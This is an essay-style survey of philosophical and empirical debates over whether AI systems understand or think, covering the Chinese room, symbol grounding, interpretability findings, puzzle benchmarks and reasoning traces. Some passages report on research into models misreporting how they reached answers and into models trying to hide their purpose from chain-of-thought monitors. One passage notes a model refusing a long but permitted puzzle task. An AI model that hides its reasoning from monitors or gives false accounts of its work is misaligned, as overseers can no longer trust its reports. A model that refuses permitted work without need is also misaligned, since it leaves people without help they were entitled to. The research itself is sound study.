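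People also understand different kinds of things, such as a language, why something happened, or a whole subject like pharmacology. Someone can understand every word on a drug label without knowing why the drug is dangerous. The most famous argument against machine understanding is about language, but blame for what happened in the clinic on Tuesday seems to depend more on understanding what drugs do to people.

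### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle attacked the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was a kind of program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that he didn't.

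Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He reads English but no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with instructions in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another by their shapes alone. The instructions also tell him which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches background information, a story and questions, or that they call what he passes back answers. Eventually the instructions are so good, and he is so quick at following them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument then goes:

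1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand any Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle added that he could also answer questions about English stories. To an outsider, his answers would look equally good in both languages, but he would understand only the English. For Searle, the Chinese symbols have no intrinsic intentionality, and following rules about their shapes can't give them any.

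The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the instructions and the stored symbols. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as nobody expects a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize everything and do the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

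But something inside him might still understand. A modern computer can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitated console may be unable to do most of what the computer can. Similarly, the memorized instructions might produce a second mind that understands Chinese but not English. Searle found this absurd, and it is strange, but as with Block's example of China, the scale makes our reaction hard to trust. A language model with ten billion internal numbers does roughly twenty billion additions and multiplications for each word or piece of a word it produces. At one calculation per second, the man would need more than 600 years for each word or piece. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves.

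According to the robot reply, shuffling symbols is not enough for understanding, but the computer could be put inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that the symbol for "hamburger" appears when there is a hamburger in front of it. Searle replied that this concedes his main point, since the program now needs help from outside. He then imagined the man inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols the man receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

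Again, Searle's answer is about the man. Whether a symbol refers to hamburgers may depend on what makes it appear and what it makes the robot do, and the man doesn't need to know about either. I think the room refutes the claim that good answers are all there is to understanding. It doesn't show that no program could understand, especially one connected to the world.

### Connecting words to the world

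In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells his example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters, so the learner can't work out what any of them mean unless some are connected to something other than words.

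Harnad thought that a modest number of words connected to perception could support many others that had no such connection of their own. For example, a system might learn to recognize horses and stripes by sight. If someone then told it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognize a zebra the first time it saw one.

Bender and Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the line and poses as one of the islanders, and for a while its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has no experience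 of the things the words refer to. When they put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its answers were useless.

Newer models can give sensible advice about bears because they have learned from far more than small talk. So Bender and Koller's example is a poor guide to what models trained on huge amounts of text will be able to say. Bender and Koller can still hold that the advice means something only to the person facing the bear.

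Many models now also learn from images. Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they turn pictures into tokens, the same kind of unit they use for pieces of words. Searle could say that these are just more symbols for the man to match. But light from an actual bridge produces a photograph of it, so the photograph is connected to the bridge without a dictionary. A model that has learned to match the word "bridge" with photographs of bridges therefore has at least part of what Harnad wanted. He also wanted a system to be able to handle things, which takes more than naming them in pictures.

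Tools give a model another connection to the world. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes software that treats a model's output as an action, such as a database query, and feeds the result into its next input. If the clinic's assistant requests a blood test and changes its advice because of the result, then the patient's blood has affected what it says about clotting. The doctor gets the same number from the same laboratory, but unlike the assistant, she has also seen people bleed.

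There is some evidence that a lack of such experience leaves gaps. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a reader should realize that she will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5, now an old model, didn't account for her being able to see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later corrected many errors of this sort by spelling out what a transparent bag lets people see. If a few more words are enough, the errors in these cases probably came from a missing piece of information, not from the models' words having no meaning.

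### What understanding might consist in

The Chinese room and the dictionary are meant to show that machines lack something, but we learn little from them about what understanding is. Philosophers of knowledge and science have proposed several accounts of it. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) surveys a number of them and adds his own.

Many philosophers say that understanding why something happens means grasping how it connects to its explanation. A medical student might memorize the sentence "this antibiotic slows the breakdown of the blood thinner." She grasps the explanation only when she sees that the blood thinner will therefore build up in the body, and that too much of it keeps the blood from clotting. Answers to related questions that fit together are evidence of this kind of understanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann,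 2026) suggests that a doctor could check whether a model's diagnosis agrees with its answers about the disease's course, complications and treatment.

Researchers can also look for the connections inside a model. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They told it about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, severe abdominal pain and slightly abnormal liver tests, and had it name one other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a symptom of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the researchers had not mentioned. They found internal activity corresponding to preeclampsia on the path from the listed symptoms to the answer. When they suppressed it, the model's first suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts.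 At least for this prompt, then, the connection between the symptoms and the disease helped to produce the answer, which did not come just from words that often appear together.

Other accounts emphasize the ability to answer "what if" questions. The engineer has something like a model of the bridge in her head, and she can change one part of it and work out what would happen to the rest. The test is whether someone answers questions about changed situations correctly, and does so because of the internal model. The Othello program from the last section passes a small version of this test, since its predictions changed correctly when researchers altered its internal representation of the board.

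Wrong answers don't always show that a program lacks an internal model. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a program that Vafa and colleagues trained on the turns of Manhattan taxi rides. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but its predictions sometimes implied impossible streets, and it did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had not learned the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in its internal activity and traced the mistakes to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's location. Similarly, a person with a good map can still get lost by misjudging where they are on it.

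One can also define understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining, generalizing, and drawing conclusions in new cases. The evidence for understanding is then good performance on a wide enough range of tasks. Barman and colleagues, whom Stuart discusses, take scientific understanding to be an ability and propose a test for it that both people and AI systems could take. The test assesses how complete an agent's representation of a phenomenon is, whether its explanations are consistent and fit the evidence, and how many "what if" questions it answers correctly. Stuart doubts that a test of behaviour can show whether an AI system has a representation at all. Block's lookup table is a problem for this approach too, because it would explain everything perfectly. One could reply that finding a ready-made answer isn't generalizing, but this reply makes understanding depend on how a system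 works inside as well as on what it can do.

Stuart thinks that abilities aren't enough for understanding. A person with perfect eyesight sees more detail than someone with slightly worse eyesight, but doesn't understand more. A radiologist who can spot a tumour in an X-ray understands something. She learned to do it through deliberate practice and has some control over how she does it, so Stuart calls it a skill. By his definition, an agent has pragmatic understanding of a system if it has the skills to manipulate that system reliably to achieve its goals and is responsible, in the sense of deserving praise, for gaining those skills. Good performance alone isn't enough evidence of pragmatic understanding, because it also matters how the agent came to perform well.

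Stuart concludes that present AI systems have no pragmatic understanding. Responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it, and he says that AlphaFold isn't aware of what a protein is. Explaining and grasping connections often take skill too, so he thinks AI systems will also often lack those kinds of understanding. He relies on what he calls the majority view in the philosophy of AI, that current systems can't bear responsibility, and says he won't argue for it.

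Stuart is writing about science, where it may be reasonable to take the majority view as given. But a sceptic can't use his account to show that the clinic's assistant can't deserve blame, because the argument would be circular. The sceptic would be saying that the assistant isn't responsible because it doesn't understand, and that it doesn't understand because it isn't responsible. Dropping responsibility from the definition of understanding would avoid the circle, but Stuart worries that we would then have to credit calculators and telescopes with epistemic achievements. He allows that a laboratory using AlphaFold can have pragmatic understanding of protein folding, because its scientists supply the skill and the responsibility. By the same reasoning, a clinic could understand its prescriptions even if its assistant did not.

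### Understanding in tiers

In *The Debate over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing. In it, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could someday understand language in a non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer stressed the role of concepts in human understanding and suggested there might be more than one kind of understanding. At the time, researchers knew much less about what happens inside these models.

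Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use evidence gathered since then. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers of it.

The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, connects different appearances of the same thing. In one study, researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model says. The next tier, state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. It can also include tracking changes, as the Othello program does.

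Principled understanding, the highest tier, means grasping the rule behind many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition that wraps around at 113, as the hours on a clock do at 12. In this arithmetic 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The model first memorized its training examples and got most new sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the new sums right.

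The researchers found that it was treating numbers as angles. It turns a number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* sets how fast the angle goes round a circle as *a* increases. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and starting again at 113 happens automatically once the angle has gone all the way round. To find the answer to *a* + *b*, the model in effect gives each candidate *c* the score

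cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which is exactly 1 when *c* is correct. A single circle would leave close competitors. For 55 + 71 with *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. With *k* = 40 it scores only −0.61, but then 30 scores 0.994. The model combines the scores from five circles with different values of *k*, and only the right answer does well on all of them. Beckmann and Queloz count this as principled understanding because one compact procedure has replaced a large collection of memorized sums and also works for sums the model never saw.

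Larger models contain similar procedures. Queloz and Beckmann report that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, uses the same 28 internal units to add numbers and to work out which month comes six months after August.

A reviewer of Beckmann and Queloz's paper raised a good objection. Someone who knew what to look for could find jet streams in the simulated winds of a climate model, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Perhaps finding a board inside the Othello program doesn't show that the program understands Othello either. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the program represents the board in a simple form, that the representation seems to have the board's grid structure, and that altering it changes the predicted moves. The grid is weak evidence, because they didn't check whether the program uses it, and an earlier study found traces of one even in randomized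 data. The effect on the moves is much stronger evidence, but altering the winds in a climate model would change its forecast too, so this effect can't be the whole difference between the two programs. Beckmann and Queloz could add that training gave the Othello program's internal board the function of representing the real one, which brings back the dispute about whether such a history can give a state a meaning of its own.

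Searle would reject all three tiers as understanding. The man in the room could work out 55 + 71 by adding the angles by hand and never learn that the symbols stood for numbers. Beckmann and Queloz call what they find inside models functionally analogous to human understanding, but someone who agrees with Searle will think the analogy leaves out what matters.

Beckmann and Queloz have a different reservation. A language model contains good procedures, memorized text and crude shortcuts, many of which work at once. In one case, researchers found a mechanism that correctly judged arguments by their logical form, but other mechanisms that responded to how plausible the statements were could outweigh it. Beckmann and Queloz therefore propose a stricter definition in their 2026 paper. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case only if it has a sound mechanism for the task, the case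 activates that mechanism correctly, and the mechanism controls the output.

By this definition, the assistant could have understood Monday's prescription but not Tuesday's, even if the model didn't change in between. The definition therefore suits questions about credit and blame, which also concern particular acts. But Queloz and Beckmann designed it to help people decide when to trust a model's output, and being trustworthy is different from deserving credit.

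### Moral understanding

A machine might understand drugs very well without understanding that it is wrong to harm patients. Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong, as opposed to knowing only that it is. The philosopher Alison Hills explained it through a list of abilities in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Someone who understands why an act is wrong can:

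- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain why it is wrong in her own words;
- conclude that it is wrong from the facts that make it wrong;
- draw the right conclusion about a similar act from similar facts;
- give the right reason when told that the act is wrong;
- give the right reason when told that a similar act is wrong.

Hills describes a woman called Eleanor who enjoys eating meat. A trustworthy friend tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without thinking further. If the friend is right, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

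Someone who follows correct advice blindly is in the same position. Suppose a senior nurse tells a trainee never to read out a diagnosis in the waiting room, and the trainee obeys only because the nurse said so. He does the right thing in the waiting room every time, but he may still leave a patient's file open on the front desk, because he doesn't see that this is wrong for the same reason. He also couldn't explain the rule to a colleague, and he would follow bad advice from the nurse too. Taking advice doesn't rule out understanding, because he could think about the rule and work out what it is for.

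Hills's list may put too much weight on the ability to explain. Some people notice at once when a patient is being humiliated and always act to stop it, but can't say much about why it is wrong. It would be odd to say they have no moral understanding. Language models are more likely to raise the opposite problem, since they can explain moral reasons fluently whether or not those reasons affect anything else they do. The abilities on the list might also require consciousness, although the philosopher Jen Semler argues that moral understanding doesn't.

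### A sum that Claude gets right

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer that 36 + 59 is 95. Queloz and Beckmann report that researchers traced the calculation and found one pathway that estimated the sum at about 92 and another that used the final digits to work out that it ends in 5. Together these give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

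The model can count as understanding this sum by Queloz and Beckmann's definition, because the two pathways are sound in combination and control the answer. It also has some of the abilities that other accounts require, since the school method correctly explains why the answer is 95. But the model fails if understanding means that someone's grasp of an explanation guides what they do, because carrying played no part in its calculation. It also fails by Stuart's definition, since he holds that AI systems deserve no praise for what they can do. Searle would say that it has only manipulated symbols.

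The same mismatch could occur in a moral case. Suppose the clinic's assistant flags a prescription because the drug has an unusual brand name, but says the combination could kill the patient. That would be the right reason for the warning, and a doctor might take it as a sign that the assistant understands what is at stake, even though the danger did not cause the assistant to flag the prescription.

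## Why tests of thinking and understanding are disputed

A test that graded only explanations would pass an assistant that gave the right explanation about bleeding but had actually reacted to a brand name. Many disputes about machine thinking concern tests with this kind of weakness, or tests that might fail a system for reasons unrelated to thinking.

### Settling the question with a test

Suppose a clinic's manager and pharmacist disagree about whether their AI assistant understands drug interactions. They agree to write 200 new prescriptions, half of them dangerous, and to say that the assistant understands if it judges at least 190 correctly. This gives them an operational definition of "understands", and they have an answer by the next afternoon. The answer may surprise either of them, and another clinic can repeat the test. Turing wanted something similar when he replaced the question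 of whether machines can think with a game.

If all the dangerous pairs come from a standard textbook table that the model learned in training, the assistant can pass the test by recalling the table. But the pharmacist may have meant that the assistant could work out an unfamiliar case. If so, psychologists would say the test has poor construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Repeating the test wouldn't help, since the assistant would recall the same table each time.

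The manager could define "understands" as getting 190 right. Nobody can refute that, because it is a choice about how to use a word, but the manager would still have to show that blame depends on a score of 190.

A test's validity can also depend on who takes it. Psychologists test children's grasp of other people's beliefs with a story in which someone puts an object away and leaves, and the object is moved before they return. A child who understands beliefs expects the person to look in the old place. Keller and Eisenmann report that Strachan and colleagues found GPT-4 as good as people at such tasks. Critics replied that the tasks had appeared in earlier publications, so the model had probably seen them in training. In another study, Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. That makes memorized wording a less likely explanation,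 but other researchers found that language models did not always solve reworded versions of a harder task. Psychologists never had to design the test for takers who had read extensively about it, because few young children have.

Failed tests can also mislead researchers. Millière and Buckner use a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. A student who knows algebra may fail an exam because she has a fever. Similarly, a model might fail because of something in the test that has little to do with the ability researchers want to measure.

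### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known recent argument of this kind began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. They chose puzzles because they could make a puzzle bigger without changing its rules and check every move with a simple program.

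In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten disks take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

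The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and each one tried every size of puzzle 25 times. An answer counted only if every move was legal and the puzzle was solved. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and was close to zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, it began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models' traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shorter near the point of collapse, although the models had plenty of room left to write. Telling them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

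Critics soon answered that the models may have reached their output limits or cut their answers short. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed to a model that stopped partway through a list of moves and gave the length of the answer as the reason. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, repeated part of the experiment. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working it out. The newer Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try. The length of the required answer is a plausible explanation for the shorter traces, since a person asked to write out a thousand moves might also stop thinking about them quite early.

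Running out of room can't be the whole explanation, though. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had enough room for 12 or 13 disks, and they failed well before that. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake usually came at around move 40. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from where it had stopped. It still had trouble at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, mostly avoiding illegal moves but repeatedly moving disks back and forth without finishing.

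The objection to the river puzzle was simpler. Shojaee and colleagues had asked models to get six or more pairs of actors and agents across in a boat for three, which mathematicians had already proved impossible. A boat for two can take at most three pairs across, a boat for three at most five, and a boat for four or more any number. The models had therefore scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle but one with fewer ways to reach a solution.

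Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the impossible versions, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. They said their main finding still held because their models mostly failed the river puzzle from three pairs onward, and three pairs need only 11 moves. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini had little difficulty solving the puzzle for three pairs with the same small boat that Shojaee and colleagues used. The early failures are therefore evidence about the models in the Apple study, but weaker evidence about reasoning models in general.

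### One mistake in a thousand moves

Scoring was the other problem. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of making *L* moves without a mistake is *p*^*L*. The table shows this chance for the Tower of Hanoi when *p* is 99.9%.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
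| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This imaginary player is exactly as careful with twelve disks as with five, but its score still collapses. This makes a more recent test hard to interpret. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) used nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. They again found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They had argued beforehand that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, whereas a model that matches patterns should collapse. But under the formula *p*^*L*, which their own paper gives, a steady reasoner with a small error rate collapses too, so an abrupt drop isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of system.

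*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to an accumulation of small random errors. Models had to give only the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and the disks' labels were scrambled so that a memorized solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves got longer, and the results fitted a formula for accumulating errors. The paper presents this as evidence that reasoning had not failed. The good fit is some evidence for that, but other processes might produce a similar curve.

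A steady error rate doesn't fit all of the Apple results. A player with a 50% chance of making a mistake in any 40 moves would fail the five-disk puzzle about four times in ten, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never failed it. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. Randomness in sampling doesn't explain the failures either, because DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier when Shojaee and colleagues removed that randomness. Occasional slips don't seem to be the only problem with large puzzles. The model may also stop working through them, as Chan saw.

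Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He had too little money to run many trials, but he concluded that the models understood the solution. That conclusion is also doubtful because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise, so a model could have memorized one. Writing out every move tests persistence and accuracy as well as reasoning, and writing the program may test memory, so neither task reliably shows whether a model has grasped the method.

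According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that he meant his reply as a joke, that it contained many mistakes, and that people were wrong to treat it as a serious rebuttal. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and Lawsen wrote in the acknowledgements that the model deserves most of the credit. The impossible puzzles are still a flaw even though the reply was a joke, and Chan and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also criticized them.

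### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who can define a word correctly usually knows what it means. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues questioned whether this is true of language models. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it picks one that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly answers that the word doesn't rhyme when asked to check.

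An exam asks only a few of the countless questions one could ask about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a good teacher knows which questions expose those misunderstandings. They write *f\** for the correct answers to every possible question about the concept, and *F* for the set of all the ways people might answer those questions. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions such that any way of answering in *F* that gets them all right also matches *f\** on every other question. If a model answers the keystone questions correctly but gets others wrong, it has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

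"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly. The failure rate was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example of the concept, and 0.40 both for producing examples and for editing them. The 0.55 is twice the actual error rate, because the researchers scaled it so that random guessing on the yes-or-no questions would score 1. The models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong.

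In another test, models produced examples of a concept and were then asked separately whether those examples fit it. The models often contradicted themselves. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone else's view of the right answer. If a model writes a poem as a haiku and later classifies it as something else, either the poem or the classification is wrong.

These models are old, and the exact numbers may not hold for current ones. The reasoning about exams doesn't depend on the numbers, but it does assume that people who define a concept correctly nearly always use it correctly. Physics teachers would doubt that. *Force Concept Inventory* (1992), by Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, presents a test for the gap between stating a concept and using it. Many students can recite Newton's law that two colliding objects push on each other equally hard, and still say that a heavy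 truck pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes on the truck. Stating the law is therefore not a good keystone question for those students.

Mancoridis and colleagues could answer that testers should choose better questions, as teachers have done by learning how students go wrong. That seems right, and it is the most useful part of their argument. But nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model might misunderstand a blood thinner. So if the clinic gives its assistant a pharmacist's licensing exam, a good score is weaker evidence of understanding than the same score from a pharmacist, even if nobody has leaked the questions.

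It is less clear that the models had no understanding of the concepts they misused. If understanding is a set of abilities, they had some of them and lacked others. If it means grasping a connection, the correct definitions might show that the models had grasped it, or the models might only have learned the sentences. The experiment shows that models can define a concept correctly and still misuse it, but how people describe that result will depend on how they already define understanding.

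### One model, two scores

Another dispute is about what is taking the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to find out what their actions do and how to win. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published its results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% and, on the same day, 99.9%.

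The scores differed because of the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came from a harness that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text available to the model when it produces its next output.

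Lin explains that a model's internal numbers stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from a game the way a person does. If it discovers on move 10 that touching a red square is fatal, it can use this on move 300 only if the discovery is still in its context or if some other software has stored it and puts it back. A harness that loses the note will make the model look as though it never learned the rule.

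Both scores measure Astra in combination with a harness. The standard harness, which produced the 62.7% score, gives less help, but it is also software that somebody designed, and Astra couldn't play at all without a harness. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do in favourable conditions.

Philosophers had a similar argument about people long before this. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. If they are right, there is no general reason to exclude a model's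 stored notes from the system that thinks. Critics reply that the notebook gives Otto information to think about but is not part of what does the thinking.

What the harness stores also matters. A harness that keeps the model's own discoveries is like Otto's notebook, while one with the solutions written into it would be more like Block's machine. Some harnesses fall in between because their designers have worked out what sort of information is worth keeping, which is part of the problem the player is supposed to solve. We can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the improvement came from the model's better memory and how much came from the designers' knowledge of what a player needs.

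The Hanoi dispute raises the same question about tools. Chan points out that a model that can run programs can solve the puzzle easily, and he asks why we should judge it without that ability when ordinary chatbots have it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would defeat the purpose of the test. In their analogy, a teacher who sets a calculus problem already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands it, so a student who uses software misses the point. They also cite Searle's Chinese room to show that someone can use tools well without understanding.

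The comparison with the exam is fair, but the Chinese room doesn't support the distinction they want to draw. Searle meant his argument to hold even when the man works entirely in his head, so it would apply equally to a model that solved the Tower of Hanoi by itself, one move at a time. Someone who accepts the argument therefore has no reason to run the puzzle test.

Lin advises stating the software, tools and sampling method whenever one describes what a system can do. This matters for the argument about blame because "this system does not think" and "this system cannot deserve blame" have to be about the same system. Suppose the clinic's software had cut the line about the blood thinner out of the record on Tuesday, to save space, before the model saw it. The model might have reasoned well about the record it was given, while the assistant as a whole missed something in the patient's file.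 If the premise rests on a test of the bare model, it does not support a conclusion about the model with its software.

### Is the trace the thinking?

Companies often label a reasoning trace "thinking", and the clinic's staff might read the assistant's trace as a record of how it reached its verdict. Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues object to this in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). Writing a trace often improves the answer, but they argue that this doesn't show that the trace means what it appears to mean, or that it records the steps by which the model reached the answer.

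*Beyond Semantics* (Stechly and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can reach a correct answer without writing valid reasoning steps. The researchers trained small models to find routes through mazes. Each training example included a trace, which listed the steps of a standard search method, and a program could check whether a trace was valid. Models trained on correct traces often produced a correct route with an invalid trace. Other models, trained on traces that belonged to different mazes, found routes about as well and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

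A person wouldn't expect copying the working for the wrong maze to help. As Millière and Buckner note, when someone writes out a proof, she relies heavily on each line to get the next. A model's trace also goes back into the model as input, so it can affect the answer, but the effect needn't depend on what the words mean. Perhaps the extra text just gives the model more steps to compute. But the maze models were small and had a single task, so large models may use their traces differently.

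*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, tested larger models by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that omitted the hint were therefore probably, at best, incomplete records of how the models reached their answers.

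Such questions are short, and the models may not have needed a trace to answer them. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues make this point in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish a trace that rationalizes an answer from one that does some of the computing. When they made tasks hard enough that a model had to work through them in writing, the model had much more difficulty keeping its real purpose out of the trace. A theoretical reason to expect this is that a model can do only so much computing before it produces its next token. Millière and Buckner cite proofs that some problems with many dependent steps can't be solved without intermediate text.

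The Apple puzzles suggest that the answer can differ even within one model. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the correct solution early in its trace, then kept exploring wrong ones. On somewhat harder puzzles, it found the correct solution only after trying wrong ones, which looks more like working something out. On the hardest puzzles, it tended to stick with an early mistake. Utsho and colleagues found that longer traces from newer models did not reliably lead to better answers.

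So there is no single answer to whether the trace is the thinking. The assistant's trace on Monday might have been necessary for the warning, or the warning might have been fixed before the model wrote any of the trace. One could test this by editing the trace, for instance by replacing the blood thinner with a harmless drug, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Doctors also give sincere but inaccurate accounts of why they did something. We don't conclude that they weren't thinking, but we stop treating the account as proof of what they thought about.

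### Looking inside the model

Since scores and traces can both mislead, it makes sense to examine what goes on in the model, and sometimes this helps a lot. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained a model on short programs that pass a value from one variable to another. For example, a program might set *a* to 5, *b* to *a*, and *c* to *b*, and the model has to give the value of *c*. Early in training, the model relied on shallow shortcuts. Later it developed a general method for following the chain, which worked for any variables and values. The researchers confirmed this by interfering with the model's internal activity and observing how its answers changed.

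A score on easy programs might not have distinguished the shortcuts from the method. The internal evidence does, so it rebuts the claim that models of this type can only match patterns, but it doesn't show that the model reasons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe inference as a transition that follows a logical rule and operates on representations made of parts, as a sentence is made of words. Millière and Buckner say it is still unclear whether Wu's model has representations of that kind. The model has a much better claim to reasoning by Buckner's lower standard, which requires only a general procedure sensitive to structure. Boghossian's standard would require the model to take the earlier lines as its reason for the answer, and nobody knows what pattern of activity would count as doing that.

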